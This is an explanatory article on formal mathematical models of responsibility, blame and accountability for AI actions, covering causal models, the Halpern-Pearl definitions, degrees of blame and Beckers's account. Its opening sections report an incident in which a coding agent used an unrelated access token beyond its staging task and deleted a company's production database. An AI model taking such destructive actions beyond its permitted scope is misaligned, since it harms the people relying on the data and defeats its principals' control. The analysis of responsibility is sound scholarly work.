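# Formal mathematical models of responsibility and accountability for the actions of AI systems

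## What the models try to capture

A formal model of responsibility is a mathematical definition that takes a description of an event (who did what, what each party knew, which rules applied) and returns a verdict or a number for each party. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have turned parts of a long debate among philosophers and lawyers into equations, and some of their work now concerns AI systems that act with little supervision. With a formal model, two people who apply the same definition to the same facts must get the same answer, and a designer can work out that answer before anything goes wrong. However, "responsible" has several meanings, and models that seem to compete often define different ones.

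An accident in April 2026 shows how those meanings differ. PocketOS is a small company that provides booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The whole incident took about nine seconds.

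The company's founder, Crane, made the accident public in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He explains that the agent was able to delete the data because it used an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software) found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete data. Railway's system ran the command without requiring confirmation. Railway later recovered the data, but rental firms were without their customer records in the meantime. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours.

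At least five parties might have to answer for this: the agent, the makers of Cursor, Anthropic, Railway, and PocketOS. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's part for later. In the statement Leib quotes, Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that online opinion went against Crane. Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited to particular operations or environments. Crane wrote that they could not. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), maintains that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the company's screens did not make clear which one to pick.

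### Five meanings of "responsible"

Having caused the loss is the least demanding of the five, and it settles little here because the loss had several causes. If the agent had stopped to ask, Crane would presumably have refused. If PocketOS had not left the token on a disk, the agent would have had nothing to use. If Railway's programming interface had held deletions for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did and as the interface does now, somebody could have undone the damage. In each case, changing that one thing and letting everything else run would have saved the database. This relation is called counterfactual dependence. It holds for the agent, PocketOS and Railway alike, and does not rank them.

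Blame depends on causation, but also on what a party knew or should have known, what else it could have done, and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. Crane's defence is about knowledge. He does not deny that his company stored the token, only that it understood what the token could do. The agent's later explanation was also about knowledge, since it attributed the deletion to an unchecked guess that the command would affect only staging. Text that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of what led to the act, and it is also disputed whether a program can be at fault at all. In formal models, the modeller usually settles that question by stipulating which parties can be blamed.

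People are also responsible for things before anything has happened, as a night nurse is responsible for a ward. Responsibility in this sense is a role, or authority that one party (the principal) has given to another (the delegate). PocketOS gave its agent a job in the staging environment. Nobody gave the agent permission to touch live data, but the token made it able to. A model of delegation has to track both what the delegate is permitted to do and what it is able to do.

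Answerability is the usual core of "accountability". *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of the idea across several disciplines, describes a relationship in which one party owes another an account of its conduct. In three successive phases, the first party gives information, the two debate it, and the second party passes judgment and perhaps imposes a sanction. The survey also cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in that field alone. Computer scientists have therefore worked with a much narrower property, that whenever someone breaks a rule, the evidence identifies somebody who broke it and never an innocent party. A token by itself is poor evidence by that standard. Railway's interface required only a valid token, so it honoured the agent's request just as it would have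 honoured one from an engineer or an automated script.

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay for harm. It can fall on a party that nobody blames, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his post. Five months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

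### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no one can be responsible for what certain machines do. The classic argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. To have that control, she must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among real alternatives. For ordinary machines, this condition clearly identifies who is responsible. The operating manual lists what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

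A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at great cost. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the system had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. He thought more careful engineering would not close it, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its creator must permit them. Society can either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

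Matthias's argument depends on what counts as prediction. He grants that a manufacturer may know how often its elevators misbehave, but he dismisses this knowledge as useless for the purpose because a rate can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. We blame a man who fires a gun into a crowd even though he could not have foreseen whom he would hit. Similarly, nobody foresaw this particular deletion at PocketOS, but the kind of event was familiar. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane's post lists earlier accidents with the same tool. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may likewise treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible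 for selling the elevator without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it could be the main one for a court.

Another reply is that existing practices can fill the gap without establishing who was in control. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point to maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused when its owners are out of reach. They propose something similar for AI agents with no traceable owner. This would secure payment but would not settle who is to blame, whereas Matthias had treated moral and legal responsibility together.

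Formal work makes the dispute over responsibility gaps more tractable by defining the term. Given a definition of "responsible" and a set of eligible agents, a responsibility gap is an outcome for which no eligible agent is responsible. Logicians can then prove when such outcomes arise.

### The approval example

Crane's first demand after the accident was that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. Suppose a company adopts such a safeguard. An AI agent asks to delete some records, and two employees each decide whether to approve. Five variables describe the case, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no.

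| Variable | Equals 1 if | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent asks to delete the records | 1 |
| R1 | the first employee approves | 1 |
| R2 | the second employee approves | 1 |
| W | someone still needs the records | 1 |
| H | harm occurs: the company loses records that someone needs | 1 |

A causal model is a set of variables like these with an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of the others and so fixes what would happen if one of them changed. In this example the first four variables take their values from outside, and only H has an interesting equation. Under the one-approval rule, deletion runs if either employee approves:

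H = A × W × max(R1, R2)

Under the two-approval rule, deletion runs only if both do:

H = A × W × min(R1, R2)

A product of zeros and ones is 1 only when every factor is 1, so harm requires a request, a need for the records, and enough approvals. In logical notation, the last factor is "R1 or R2" in the first equation and "R1 and R2" in the second.

Modellers use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. They make an intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and recalculating the variables that depend on it. If R1 is set to 0 in the actual case, the two-approval rule gives min(0, 1) = 0, and the harm does not occur. The one-approval rule gives max(0, 1) = 1, and the harm still occurs. The harm therefore depends counterfactually on the first employee's approval only under the two-approval rule, although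 she did the same thing with the same result under both. The same is true of the second employee. The harm depends counterfactually on the agent's request under both rules, because setting A to 0 prevents it in either case.

Under the one-approval rule, the employees still seem to have had something to do with the harm, since H is 0 if R1 and R2 are both 0. Cases where either of two acts would have been enough have motivated much of the theory, including the "degree of responsibility" defined by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which measures how close an act came to being decisive.

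A company's logs contain only observations, which can mislead a reader about the effects of interventions. In a variant where both employees always follow the same supervisor's advice, the logs would show the records surviving whenever the first employee refused. A reader might infer that her refusal was enough to save them. Under the one-approval rule that is false, because her colleague had to refuse as well. If the supervisor advised approval and an intervention changed only the first employee's decision to a refusal, her colleague would still approve and the deletion would run.

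There remains what the employees believed. Before deciding, each put a 20% chance on the records being needed and, independently, a 90% chance on the other approving. Independence means that the two chances multiply, so each employee had four possible situations in view:

| | Other employee approves | Other employee refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone needs the records | 18% | 2% |
| Nobody needs the records | 72% | 8% |

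This table shows each employee's epistemic state, meaning what she thinks possible before she acts and how probable she thinks each possibility is. The actual situation turned out to be the one in the 18% cell. These percentages matter for blame, but they don't appear in the equation for H because the records vanish regardless of what anyone believed.

### What a model has to specify

Any formal model of responsibility needs inputs: the variables, their actual values and equations, the list of eligible agents and, for some purposes, beliefs, costs or rules of conduct. It cannot assess anything the modeller leaves out. None of the five variables represents the manager who decided how many approvals to require, so a model built on them alone has no result for that person. The modeller could add a variable for the number of approvals required. But both employees approved, so the harm would have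 occurred under either rule, and by the test of counterfactual dependence the manager's choice made no difference to it. That choice did, however, determine whether either employee could have prevented the harm alone.

A model also needs a rule for deriving an answer from the inputs. "An agent is responsible if the harm depended on its act" is a complete rule, though a crude one. Under the one-approval rule, this definition makes the AI agent responsible but neither employee. If the modeller then decides that only people can be responsible, nobody is. The resulting responsibility gap comes from the definition, not from unpredictable behaviour by a machine.

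A model's output also needs a defined meaning. Suppose a model returns 0.5 for the first employee. The number might measure how close she came to being decisive, her share of a total divided among everyone involved, or the fraction of the bill she should pay. Under the two-approval rule, for example, either employee could have prevented the harm by refusing, so both can score 1 on a scale of decisiveness. If the scores are shares of a total of 1, they cannot both be 1, and raising one employee's score means lowering someone else's.

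## How close an act came to being decisive

Counterfactual dependence clears both employees under the one-approval rule, because either approval would have been enough without the other. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. The test does worse as groups grow. If eleven people all vote for the same candidate, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the win.

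The test also fails when one act produces the outcome before another can. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall that recurs throughout this literature, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw. Yet most people would say that she broke the bottle and he did not. Philosophers call this preemption. Counting every act that would have been enough to break the bottle as a cause does not fix the test, because Billy's throw would then be a cause too.

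### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2001 Halpern and Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the modern form of causal models, proposed a definition meant to handle both problems. They kept counterfactual dependence but allowed the modeller to test for it after changing some of the circumstances. A vote in an 11–0 win counts as a cause because the result would have depended on it if five other voters had switched. The main difficulty is deciding which changes to allow.

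Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition as conditions on a proposed cause, such as Suzy's throw, and an outcome, such as the bottle shattering:

- AC1: The proposed cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2(a): There is some setting of other variables (a contingency) under which changing the proposed cause would have prevented the outcome.
- AC2(b): Under the same contingency, leaving the proposed cause as it was still produces the outcome, even if the modeller resets any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values.
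- AC3: The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "Suzy throws and sneezes" would be a cause as well.

The verdict on the rock throwers depends on the model. The obvious one has three yes-or-no variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). It needs one equation:

BS = max(ST, BT)

This has the same structure as the one-approval rule, with the agent's request and the need for the records taken for granted. Suzy's throw is a cause because, under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. By the same argument, Billy's throw is also a cause. That would be correct if the rocks had hit together, but the model cannot represent the difference between that case and Hall's.

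Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw meets the conditions as before. For Billy's throw, the natural contingency to test is that Suzy does not throw. AC2(a) then holds, since the bottle shatters only if Billy throws. But AC2(b) fails when BH (Billy's rock hits) is reset to its actual value, which was 0 because his rock never reached an intact bottle. With ST (Suzy throws) set to 0, BT (Billy throws) kept at 1 and BH reset to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause either.

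The result depends on including the variable BH in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude more generally that blaming one act rather than another requires a variable whose value would differ between the two cases. Lawyers already do this, for instance when they use the side on which a bullet entered to show which of two people fired the fatal shot.

### Two revisions

The definition has changed twice since 2001. Hopkins and Pearl found the first problem using a story in which Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob never fires. Carl loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The 2001 definition makes Ann's loading a cause of the death, because it would have been decisive if Bob had fired and Carl had not. A version published in 2005 requires the outcome to occur even when only part of that contingency holds. If Carl does not fire and Bob behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so Ann's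 loading no longer counts as a cause.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern tightened AC2 further. The modeller may freeze other variables only at their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. Suzy's throw still qualifies as a cause because, with BH frozen at 0, the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown. Billy's throw does not qualify because, whichever variables are frozen, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

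This simplification changes the verdict on the employees. Under the one-approval rule, the first employee's approval is no longer a cause by itself, because her colleague did not refuse and the modeller may not suppose that he did. The two approvals together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Under the two-approval rule, each approval is a cause by itself. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the definition now distinguishes between the two rules.

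The 2015 version also removes some strange results. In a 17–2 election, the older versions count only the 17 winning votes as causes of the victory. But if the ballot also lists a third candidate who receives no votes, they count the two losing votes as causes too. This is because eight of the winner's supporters could have switched to the third candidate, and a switch by one of the losing voters would then have produced a tie. The 2015 version excludes this possibility because none of the winner's supporters actually switched.

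However, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour found a case where the 2015 version seems to give a bad result. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join him in a murder, and they shoot the victim at the same time. Either shot would have killed. The death depends on the leader, because the follower would not have fired without him. But if the leader still shoots, the victim dies whether or not the follower does. The leader is therefore the only cause, and the follower is not even part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result", although they accept the same answer for a machine, where it identifies the component to replace. They report that Halpern endorses the verdict for this structure.

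The approval example has a similar case, in which the second employee always copies the first. Under the one-approval rule, he is then not part of any cause by the 2015 definition, whereas an employee who made up his own mind would be. That seems backwards for a system of human oversight.

### Counting the changes

All these versions treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern wanted to say that a voter in an 11–0 win is less responsible than one in a 6–5 win, although every winning vote is a cause under the 2001 definition, on which they built. Their degree of responsibility is 0 for an act that is not a cause. For one that is, it equals

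1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the act. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. The losing voters have 0.

In the approval example, the harm depends on the agent's request under both rules, so the agent always has a degree of 1. Under the one-approval rule, each employee's approval becomes decisive only if the other refuses. That is one change, so each employee has a degree of 1/2. Under the two-approval rule, both approvals are already decisive, so each employee also has a degree of 1.

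| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 for each of 6 winning voters | 6 |
| One-approval rule | Agent 1, each employee 1/2 | 2 |
| Two-approval rule | Agent 1, each employee 1 | 3 |

The degrees add up to different totals in different cases, so they are not shares of a whole, and using them to divide a bill can collect the wrong amount. For example, if a $100 bottle breaks only when two rocks hit it, both throwers have a degree of 1, and charging each $100 would collect twice the loss. The measure also applies to all variables, including those that don't represent anyone's conduct. The need for the records (W) has a degree of 1 under both rules, because without it there would have been no harm. A modeller who finds that odd can treat W as a background condition, which the definition excludes as a cause.

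The count is more obviously useful to engineers. Chockler and Halpern suggest applying it to outcomes a designer wants to protect, where a component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. Suppose both employees refuse the agent's request. Under the one-approval rule, each refusal has a degree of 1 for the survival of the records, because one mistaken approval would have lost them. Under the two-approval rule, each has a degree of 1/2, because losing the records would have taken two mistaken approvals. The two-approval rule is safer, and it gives the employees lower degrees than the one-approval rule when the records survive but higher degrees when they are lost.

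A scale that measures only how close an act came to being decisive misses other differences. The sole voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, though the second could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure, and they mention work on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method for dividing a total among contributors.

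They also discuss a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting the variables so that the heavier load counts for more. The 1/2 appears to be a slip. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both people have a degree of 1 by the paper's own definition. The proposed weights would not separate them either, because the formula divides the weight of an act by that weight plus the weight of whatever else must change, and here nothing else must change. The weights would matter only if each load could have broken the porch alone, and the degrees would then be 0.9 and 0.1.

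### Two modellers, two answers

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. In the three-variable model, her throw is decisive only if Billy does not throw, so her degree is 1/2. In the five-variable model, the modeller can hold BT at 1 and BH at 0, which are their actual values, so k is 0 and her degree is 1. But in this contingency Billy throws and misses when Suzy does not throw, although he has perfect aim in the story. Halpern and Pearl considered a version of the definition that lets the modeller decide which settings are "allowable". If the modeller excludes this setting, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give her 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in a worked example.

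The same thing can happen with a company's logs. Suppose that under the one-approval rule the first employee's approval triggered the deletion, and her colleague's arrived a moment later. A modeller who ignores the timing gives each a degree of 1/2. Another modeller adds variables for whose approval triggered the deletion, like SH and BH. The second employee then gets 0, and the first gets 1, or 1/2 if the modeller excludes the contingency in which the second employee's approval alone would not have worked. Both employees did the same thing on the same information. The definition does not settle whether a moment's difference should matter, because that depends on what the company wants to hold people responsible for.

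Whether an act counts as a cause can depend on which values a variable can take. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100. Under the 2015 definition, the larger polluter is the sole cause in either case, though Halpern notes that the law would typically treat both as causes.

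Halpern and Hitchcock argue that only part of a model is open to this kind of choice. Once the modeller has fixed the variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can in principle check them. The choice of variables is partly subjective. For example, a traffic engineer may say that the road design caused a car crash, while a psychologist may say that the driver's recent breakup did, and both answers can be reasonable. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* extends the point to the choice of allowable contingencies.

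In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern replies that this dependence on the model is "a feature of the definition". People who disagree about a cause often disagree about how to describe the situation, and the definition moves their argument to that description, which lawyers already argue about. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because both sides must write down their assumptions and either can challenge them. It is less reassuring if only one side can build the model, since a company that models its own accidents could leave out the variable for its design decisions. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which uses the 2015 version of the definition, points to the bias of modellers and the question of who may create the models.

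One way to constrain these choices is to rank situations by how normal they are and consider only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. The equations alone are not enough, because cases that people judge differently can have the same equations. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which is the same equation as in the three-variable bottle model. Yet few people would say that the antidote saved him. A definition based only on the equations would have to treat the antidote like a rock in the bottle model. With a ranking, the modeller can exclude the contingency in which someone poisons the coffee, because it is less normal than what happened.

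Modellers can also disagree about the ranking, and Halpern acknowledges the worry that it gives them "too much flexibility". Rosenberg and Glymour press this point in their review of his book, using the example of Suzy and Billy. If it is abnormal for the accurate Billy to throw and miss an intact bottle, as the story suggests, then Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern's answer in the book is that this possibility "does not seem so abnormal". The reviewers think he says so because he needs it to be true, and nothing else in the story seems to support him.

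Adding detail to a model does not always lead modellers to agree. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern proved that a verdict can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" forever as the modeller adds variables, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the old ones. His proof uses new variables that matter only when they take exceptional values. If the modeller counts such values as abnormal, further detail can turn a single act from a cause into a non-cause but never back. Halpern finds the alternation disconcerting but not a real problem, since most features that people discover late matter only in very unusual circumstances. He admits that the assumption behind the stable result is strong. Still, the result suggests testing a model by adding plausible variables and seeing whether its verdict changes.

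### What happens in large systems

The answer can also be hard to find even when everyone accepts the model. Under the 2015 definition, a modeller testing one act must find a set of other variables to hold fixed. With 60 other variables, there are 2^60 possible sets, more than a billion billion.

There is probably no fast method that works in every case. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single act is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed contingency quickly, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The problem is equally hard under the 2001 definition when every variable is yes-or-no. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, showed that the 2005 revision made this case harder, moving it up a level in the standard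 hierarchy of difficult problems. The 2015 version reversed that increase, which is part of its appeal.

Finding an exact degree takes relatively little more computation than reaching a yes-or-no verdict. A program that could answer questions such as "is the degree at least 1/4?" could find the exact degree by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, which takes about ten questions for a thousand variables. Most of the computation goes into answering each question.

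These results describe the worst case, and in many real cases the degree is easy to compute. Under a simple vote or approval rule, it can be found by counting, however many people take part. The computation is more likely to be hard where many components affect one another irregularly, as they might in a network of AI agents that act on each other's outputs. There, it can be easier to support an accusation than to refute one. With yes-or-no variables and the 2001 definition, an investigator can show that someone's degree is at least 1/3 by finding two changes that would have made the act decisive. Showing that the degree is lower requires ruling out every contingency with two changes or fewer, and showing that it is 0 requires ruling out every contingency, however many changes it involves.

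Even an undisputed degree of responsibility would not settle who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definitions, though they think moral judgement requires both. They write that Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly also means considering what else he could have done. In another of their examples, a child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations he thought possible beforehand, might well be 0.

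## What the agent knew, could have done and intended

To work out a degree of blame, for the child who poked at the trigger or for any other agent, a modeller lists the situations the agent thought possible and how probable each one seemed. The modeller then finds the degree of responsibility the act would have in each situation and takes the weighted average:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

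Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which he has. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each man thought the live bullets were equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the man with the live bullets was mistakenly certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility is still 1 but his degree of blame is 0.

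In the approval example, the first employee thought there was a 20% chance that someone needed the records and a 90% chance that her colleague would approve. If nobody needs the records, there is no harm and her degree of responsibility is 0. If someone does, the one-approval rule gives her 1/2 when her colleague also approves and 1 when he refuses. Her degree of blame is therefore

0.2 × (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.11

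Under the two-approval rule, harm occurs only if he approves too, in which case her approval is decisive. Her degree of blame is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18.

### Whose probabilities?

These figures use what the employee actually believed, which is not always a fair standard. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor considered no situation in which the drug could kill, so relative to his own beliefs his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature documents the danger, so the doctor should have known about it and taken the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. Blame could also be measured relative to the doctor's beliefs after the death, and different legal theories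 have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

The formula gives no reason to prefer one of them, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the first employee could have learned from a shared list that someone needed the records. If a modeller uses the beliefs the employee would have had after reading it, the 20% becomes 100% and her degree of blame rises fivefold, to 0.55 under the one-approval rule and 0.90 under the two-approval rule.

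Crane's defence of PocketOS depends on the same choice. The company's degree of blame is close to 0 given what it knew about its token, but much higher given what it would have known if it had tested what the token could do. Whether a small company should have run that test is a moral or legal question.

### Raising the chance of harm

Degree of blame takes no account of what else the agent could have done, or at what cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put both into a measure they call blameworthiness. It starts from how much likelier the harm is if the agent performs act a than if it performs an alternative b:

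d = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if b))

The measure then reduces this difference if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = d × (N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) and c(b) are the expected costs of the two acts to the agent, and N is a constant that the modeller chooses to be larger than the cost of any available act. If there are several alternatives, the modeller uses the one that gives the highest figure.

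The cost term deals with cases such as Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame Bob. The fraction, and so his blameworthiness, is close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, but it approaches 1 as N grows, until cost hardly matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that how much cost reduces blame is somewhat subjective.

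An agent also has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. In another example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would cut one person's risk of death to 20% but would not help the other five. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, before costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

Under the one-approval rule, the first employee's approval makes the chance of harm 20%. If she had refused, it would still have been 18%, because her colleague would probably have approved. So her blameworthiness before the cost term is 0.02, while her degree of blame is 0.11. Under the two-approval rule, refusing would have cut the chance from 18% to 0, so her blameworthiness is 0.18, the same as her degree of blame.

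The two measures differ in how they treat the cases in which someone needs the records and both employees approve, which have a probability of 18%. Blameworthiness excludes these cases because her refusal would change nothing under the one-approval rule. Degree of blame counts them at half weight because she would be decisive if her colleague refused. This adds 0.09, which is the difference between 0.11 and 0.02. Under the two-approval rule, she is decisive whenever harm occurs, so the two measures are equal.

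### What a second reviewer does to blame

An employee with sole power to approve would score 0.20 on both measures. If the company also lets a colleague approve, and either approval is enough, her blameworthiness falls by nine-tenths, although she makes the same decision on the same information and the records are no safer. Her blameworthiness under this rule is 0.2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to his approval, so it falls as she becomes more confident that he will approve. If both must approve, it is 0.2 × p, so expecting him to approve makes her more blameworthy. This is a reason to require both approvals, in addition to the extra protection for the records.

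However, the two-approval rule also has a loophole. Suppose she believes that her colleague checks requests carefully and would approve only 10% of the time when someone needs the records. Her blameworthiness for approving without looking is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If he believes the same about her and doesn't look either, his blameworthiness is also 0.02, and so is each person's degree of blame. Requiring two approvals keeps these figures high only if neither person relies on the other to check. A modeller could address this by using the beliefs the two people should have had about each other, but that again requires a judgement from outside the formula.

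Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar result for fishermen who all overfish because each justifiably expects the others to. Each fisherman may be much less blameworthy than he would be if the blame were split equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest assessing the fishermen as a group first, which leaves the problem of dividing the group's blame.

The cost term can also lower a reviewer's blameworthiness, but it does so by less if she had a low-cost way to avoid the harm. Suppose that approving costs the first employee nothing, refusing costs her 10 units because it holds up her team's work, and N is 20. Under the two-approval rule, her blameworthiness relative to refusing is 0.18 × 10/20 = 0.09. Now suppose she could also have checked whether anyone needed the records, at a cost of 1 unit, and refused only if someone did. Given the 20% chance of a delay,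 this would cost 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units on average and cut the chance of harm to 0. Her blameworthiness relative to checking is 0.18 × 17/20 = 0.153. If N were 11, the two figures would be about 0.016 and 0.131. The modeller's choice of N therefore matters most when every alternative has a high cost.

### Beckers's definition for AI systems

If each employee is certain that the other will approve, the one-approval rule gives both a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers two assassins who are each certain that the other will shoot, and finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a result of 0 in a similar case, in which a man votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, but they add that nobody could be certain of the army's success. Even near-certainty gives a figure near 0, however,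 and an employee who is 99% sure that her colleague will approve has a blameworthiness of 0.002.

Beckers wants a definition that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use when they make decisions. In his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely, or
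- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would be a cause of it.

The second possibility applies to the assassins. He also requires the agent to have had control over its act, but assumes that an AI system has this control whenever its program runs correctly. The machine itself can therefore be responsible, whereas Matthias looked for control only among people.

His causal condition builds on the NESS test from legal theory, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the set would not guarantee it alone. Under the one-approval rule, the request, the need for the records and the first employee's approval together guarantee the harm, whatever her colleague does. Without her approval, the other two conditions do not guarantee it, so she is a cause, and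 by the same reasoning so is her colleague.

The plain test gives wrong answers in longer causal chains. If Suzy does not throw her rock and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, the test counts her failure to throw as a cause, because it left the bottle intact for his rock to hit. Beckers therefore also requires that the alternative act not cause the outcome along the same chain or part of it. If Suzy had thrown, her rock would have broken the bottle along part of that chain, so her failure to throw no longer counts as a cause.

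Beckers prefers his condition to the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, partly because of a variant of the story about Ann, Bob and Carl. In the variant, Carl shoots the prisoner only because Bob does not fire. Ann's loading of Bob's gun is as irrelevant as before, but the 2015 definition makes it part of a cause, while Beckers's condition excludes it. His condition also counts the employee who always copies his colleague's approval as a cause, which the 2015 definition does not.

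Beckers also criticizes a 2012 account by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in which an agent is responsible if it caused the outcome and could have made itself less likely to be a cause. He objects with an example in which a bomb explodes if either of two assassins turns on a switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will do so. By turning on his own switch, he raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. However, one of the bomb's detonators works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, so if the first assassin turns his switch on, the second's leaving his off also counts as a cause. Turning it on therefore lowers the second assassin's chance of being a cause from 60% to 40%, so he would not be responsible under Braham and van Hees's account.

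Beckers concludes that reducing the chance of the outcome must come first. This is plausible, but the example is a little contrived. It works only because, under the causal definitions, an untouched switch counts as a cause of an explosion that another detonator would have produced anyway.

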